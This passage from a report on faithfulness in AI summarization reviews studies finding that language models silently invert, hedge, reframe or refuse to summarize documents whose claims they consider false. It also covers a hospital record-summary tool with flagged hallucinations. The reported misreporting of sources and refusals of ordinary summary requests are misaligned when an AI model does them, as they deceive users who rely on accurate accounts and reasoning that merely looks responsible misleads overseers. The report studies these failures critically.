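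GPT-5's good result here is hard to reconcile with its rate of more than 10% on Vectara's new articles. The two tests compared it with different models, since Yuan and Zhang included no small ones like Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The tests also used different detectors, and Tamber and colleagues had found that AlignScore performed close to chance on summaries by large language models. Neither result is strong enough evidence to reject the other.

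Yuan and Zhang also varied how much the reasoning models could think. More thinking did not reliably improve the summaries and could make them less consistent with the source. This may be because a summary needs few of the intermediate steps that a mathematical problem does, so extra thinking mostly adds material that could end up in the output.

### Documents that a model disagrees with

R1 added material to a source it had no reason to doubt. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied what models do with a source they take to be false. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents, averaging 264 words. The documents in each pair differ only in one claim, presented as the conclusion of a large multi-institution study. The claim agrees with what models generally hold to be true in the *confirming* version and conflicts with it in the *opposing* version. Models were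 asked to summarize the document in one sentence.

Four of the ten categories concern safety, including health misinformation and social prejudice. Three test plain knowledge with false facts and false mathematics. The last three cover historical, political and unsettled scientific questions and serve as controls, because models have no firm answers stored for them.

A language model, Qwen-2.5 32B, sorted each output into one of eight types. Here they are for an invented document in which a large study confirmed that antibiotics cure colds:

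| Type | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | A large study confirmed that antibiotics cure colds. | faithful |
| Separate disclaimer | A large study confirmed that antibiotics cure colds. [Note: this contradicts medical evidence.] | faithful |
| Hedging | A study claims that antibiotics cure colds. | unfaithful |
| Editorial label | A study falsely concluded that antibiotics cure colds. | unfaithful |
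| Appended correction | A study confirmed that antibiotics cure colds. However, they don't work on viruses. | unfaithful |
| Reframing | In this fictional study, antibiotics cure colds. | unfaithful |
| Refusal | I can't summarize this document. | unfaithful |
| Silent inversion | A large study confirmed that antibiotics do not cure colds. | unfaithful |

The *FaithGap* is the difference between the two versions in the share of faithful outputs:

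$$\text{FaithGap} = F_{\text{confirming}} - F_{\text{opposing}}$$

Llama-3.1 70B summarized 95.7% of the confirming documents faithfully and 69.6% of the opposing ones, a gap of 26.1 points. The documents in a pair differ only in the claim, so a general weakness at summarizing would lower both scores equally and wouldn't produce this gap.

The gap was positive for every model tested and grew with model size within each family. It was 7.2 points for Llama-3.1 8B, less than a third of the 70B version's gap. For OLMo-3 after preference training, it was 11.3 points at 7 billion parameters and 24.7 at 32 billion. With the plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at 32.3 points. Nearly all summaries on the control topics were faithful, which suggests that a model departs from the document only when it has a firm belief of its own.

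### The stage of training at which the gap appears

Tulu-3 and OLMo-3 are open models whose developers also released versions from the middle of post-training. This let Zahraei and colleagues measure the gap after instruction tuning and again after preference training with DPO:

| Model | After instruction tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 |

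Before DPO, the larger Tulu model had the smaller gap, although it presumably contained more factual knowledge. That knowledge alone was therefore not enough to make the model rewrite false claims. Preference training seems to have changed how the model used that knowledge. The reinforcement learning that followed made little difference.

The kind of failure changed too. On the safety documents, Tulu-3 70B gave faithful summaries 90.9% of the time after instruction tuning and 36.3% after DPO. Silent inversions, in which a summary reports the opposite of the document's finding without indicating the change, rose from 6.2% to 46.9% of summaries, while hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

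Zahraei and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for inventing content that the source lacks, and treat their subject, the suppression or alteration of content that the source has, as separate. Silent inversion still overlaps with hallucination as defined in this report, because a false account of what a study found contradicts the source and is therefore an intrinsic hallucination. A refusal or a hedge is not a hallucination, since neither asserts anything that the source doesn't support.

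They call the effect *alignment-induced unfaithfulness* and suggest that preference training penalizes models for repeating a harmful claim, even in a summary. Their controlled experiment supports this only partly. They trained Llama-3.1 8B on Tulu-3's data, once with the safety examples and once without. Removing the examples improved faithfulness on safety documents by 7.5 points, which suggests they are one cause of rewriting on sensitive topics, but it reduced the overall gap after DPO only from 21.8 to 20.2 points.

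A second check also only partly supports the explanation. The researchers used Tulu-3's reward model, which scores answers for training, to compare faithful and unfaithful summaries. It scored the faithful summary higher in 97.4% of pairs on the control topics and in 78.6% on safety topics, where the problem is worst. That is still most pairs, so if the reward model reflects the preference data, training did not simply teach models to override such documents.

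The best evidence that preference data matters comes from an experiment in which Zahraei and colleagues changed it. They rebuilt the DPO pairs so that the preferred answers were faithful summaries of opposing documents, then repeated only the DPO stage. The gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7. This is encouraging for developers, who control this data, but about half the gap remained after training aimed directly at removing it.

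### Reasoning and stricter prompts

Asking a model to think step by step before summarizing often made its summaries less faithful. Llama-3.1 70B's faithful share on the opposing documents fell from 69.6% to 54.3%, and its gap grew to 40.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6's share fell from 66.7% to 10.3% on the opposing documents and from 99.0% to 42.4% on the confirming ones, so its gap stayed at about 32 points. Claude often treated a document as parody or a thought experiment, even when the claim was correct. The FaithGap doesn't capture this kind of failure because it measures only the difference between the two versions.

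In 96.7% of its written reasoning on safety documents, Claude argued that the document was misinformation or otherwise untrustworthy and used this to justify not reporting the claim. Zahraei and colleagues worry most about this pattern because it looks responsible to a person checking the reasoning. GPT-4o most often failed by discussing the document's structure and style without mentioning that it was about to change the claim, so its failure seems harder to catch. DeepSeek-V3 did best, with faithful reasoning and output in 81.3% of cases.

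The researchers requested this reasoning in the prompt, so the result may not carry over to models that developers trained to reason. It also differs from Vectara's result, in which "Let's think step-by-step" lowered V3's hallucination rate, though the two tests used different kinds of source. Thinking longer may help a model find the right facts in an ordinary article, but it gives the model time to find reasons to doubt a suspicious one.

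Some models did better with a stricter prompt that told them to report only what the document states and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgment about whether the claim is true. On the opposing documents, the share of faithful responses rose by 17.5 percentage points for GPT-4o and 17.2 for Llama-3.1 70B. The median gain across fifteen models was 8.8 points, but five got worse.

Gemma-3 12B lost 6.6 points overall and 26.3 on the socially sensitive documents. Under the earlier prompt, it had often reported the document's claim and then added a separate disclaimer, which counts as faithful. The new prompt ruled out disclaimers, and Gemma apparently produced something less faithful than a plain report instead. A prompt that asked for the document's claim first and any disagreement in a separate note would still allow disclaimers.

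The problem extended beyond summaries. Using the same documents, the researchers asked models what the study had concluded and, in a second test, whether the document supported a given claim. Across 19 open models, the average gap on safety topics was 30.6 points in the first test and 33.0 in the second, compared with less than one point on the control topics. Claude Sonnet's gap was 45.4 points when the researchers asked for the conclusion in the document's own language, which should require little more than copying.

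### How far the result reaches

The documents all have the same strange style, with claims such as a consortium of institutions confirming that two plus two is five. A person given such a report would suspect a joke or a test, as ChatGPT may have when Xie and colleagues gave it a sentence that placed the Washington Monument in London. A model fails this test if it calls the document fictional, but that is a reasonable guess about where the document came from.

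To test whether the effect occurs with natural text, Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 real posts containing health misinformation. With a plain prompt, 37% to 46% of the summaries were unfaithful. Silent inversion fell to two cases in 4,592 responses, and hedging became the most common failure. Hedging is a mild fault here, because "the author claims" is a normal way to summarize a stranger's health claims. The test also included no accurate posts for comparison, so the models might have hedged just as often about those.

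The word "silently" in the title is too broad for what the scoring counts as unfaithful. Of Claude Sonnet's outputs for the opposing safety documents, 46.6% were refusals and only 1.3% were silent inversions. A refusal doesn't help someone who needs the summary, but they can see that the model refused. The scoring also treats a separate disclaimer as faithful and an appended correction as unfaithful, although the two differ little, since both tell the reader what the document concluded and that the model disagrees.

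A single language model applied these labels, and it agreed closely with human annotators. Kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.95 on whether an output was faithful and 0.87 on its exact type. The definitions of the labels are therefore a bigger concern than how the model applied them. Each tested model also produced only one summary per document and prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were the only models from outside the open families, so newer systems may behave differently.

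None of this accounts for the Tulu-3 result. With the same documents, judge and definitions, the rate of silent inversions rose from 6.2% before DPO to 46.9% after it. Something in that stage of training made the model report the opposite of the source far more often.

### Correcting a false source in the open

There is a good case for not simply repeating a false source. Someone who asks for a summary of a web page on antibiotics may act on the summary, and fluent wording can make a bad page look more trustworthy. Zahraei and colleagues accept that a model should intervene when a user wants to know what to do, but they object to a model rewriting a document when the user has asked what the document says.

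Many people need an accurate account of a text that contains false claims. A fact-checker collecting health myths cannot use a summary that corrects them. A lawyer needs to know what a witness said, even if it could not have happened. A doctor needs the patient's own description of the symptoms, because a mismatch with medical knowledge may be the important finding.

Models also sometimes mistake accurate sources for false ones. A model trained before an election could treat a correct report of the result as an error. If it silently corrects the report, the reader gets only the model's outdated information, attributed to a document that never stated it. A separate note would leave the report intact, and a reader who knows better could ignore the note. Claude treated many true claims in the confirming documents as suspect, which suggests that this risk is real.

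A program that extracts claims into a database or asks for a one-word verdict may have no place for a note that the source could be wrong, and the next program in the chain may discard the note. Developers would have to provide a separate field for doubts. Without one, the model must either repeat a falsehood or misreport the source, and the task of reporting the source calls for repeating the falsehood.

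### A record tool in seven hospitals

In hospitals, the source is the patient's record, which the people who use the summary often have little time to read. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports on an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues. They evaluated Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarizes records in a seven-hospital system, using 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters.

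An automatic detector split each summary into single facts and checked them. The researchers developed it on 30 summaries and tested it against doctors' judgments on five others, where it agreed with the doctors on 96.95% of 295 facts. On the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts as hallucinations, an average of about seven per summary.

Yesil Science calls these facts fabricated, which goes further than the evidence. The detector disagreed with the doctors on about 3% of the facts they checked. If all these disagreements were false alarms and the same error rate held elsewhere, the true figure would be around 9%. That estimate is based on only five summaries and could be wrong in either direction. The flagged share is eight times the 1.47% of sentences that Asgari and colleagues' clinicians marked in machine-written notes, but the two studies counted different units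 and tested different systems.

The tool drew on an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. This may not be a fault, because hospital records contain a lot of repetition and old material. But a summary can be faithful to the notes it used and still mislead a doctor if it left out a later note that reversed the diagnosis. When the researchers had the tool summarize the same case again, only 37.9% of 385 pairs of summaries had the same meaning. Some of the differences may have been harmless changes in what the tool included, but two doctors treating the same patient could still have received different accounts.

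In the survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% were comfortable relying on its output with little verification. Because the summaries had around seven flagged facts each, clinicians who relied on them this way would probably miss some errors that a check against the record would have caught.
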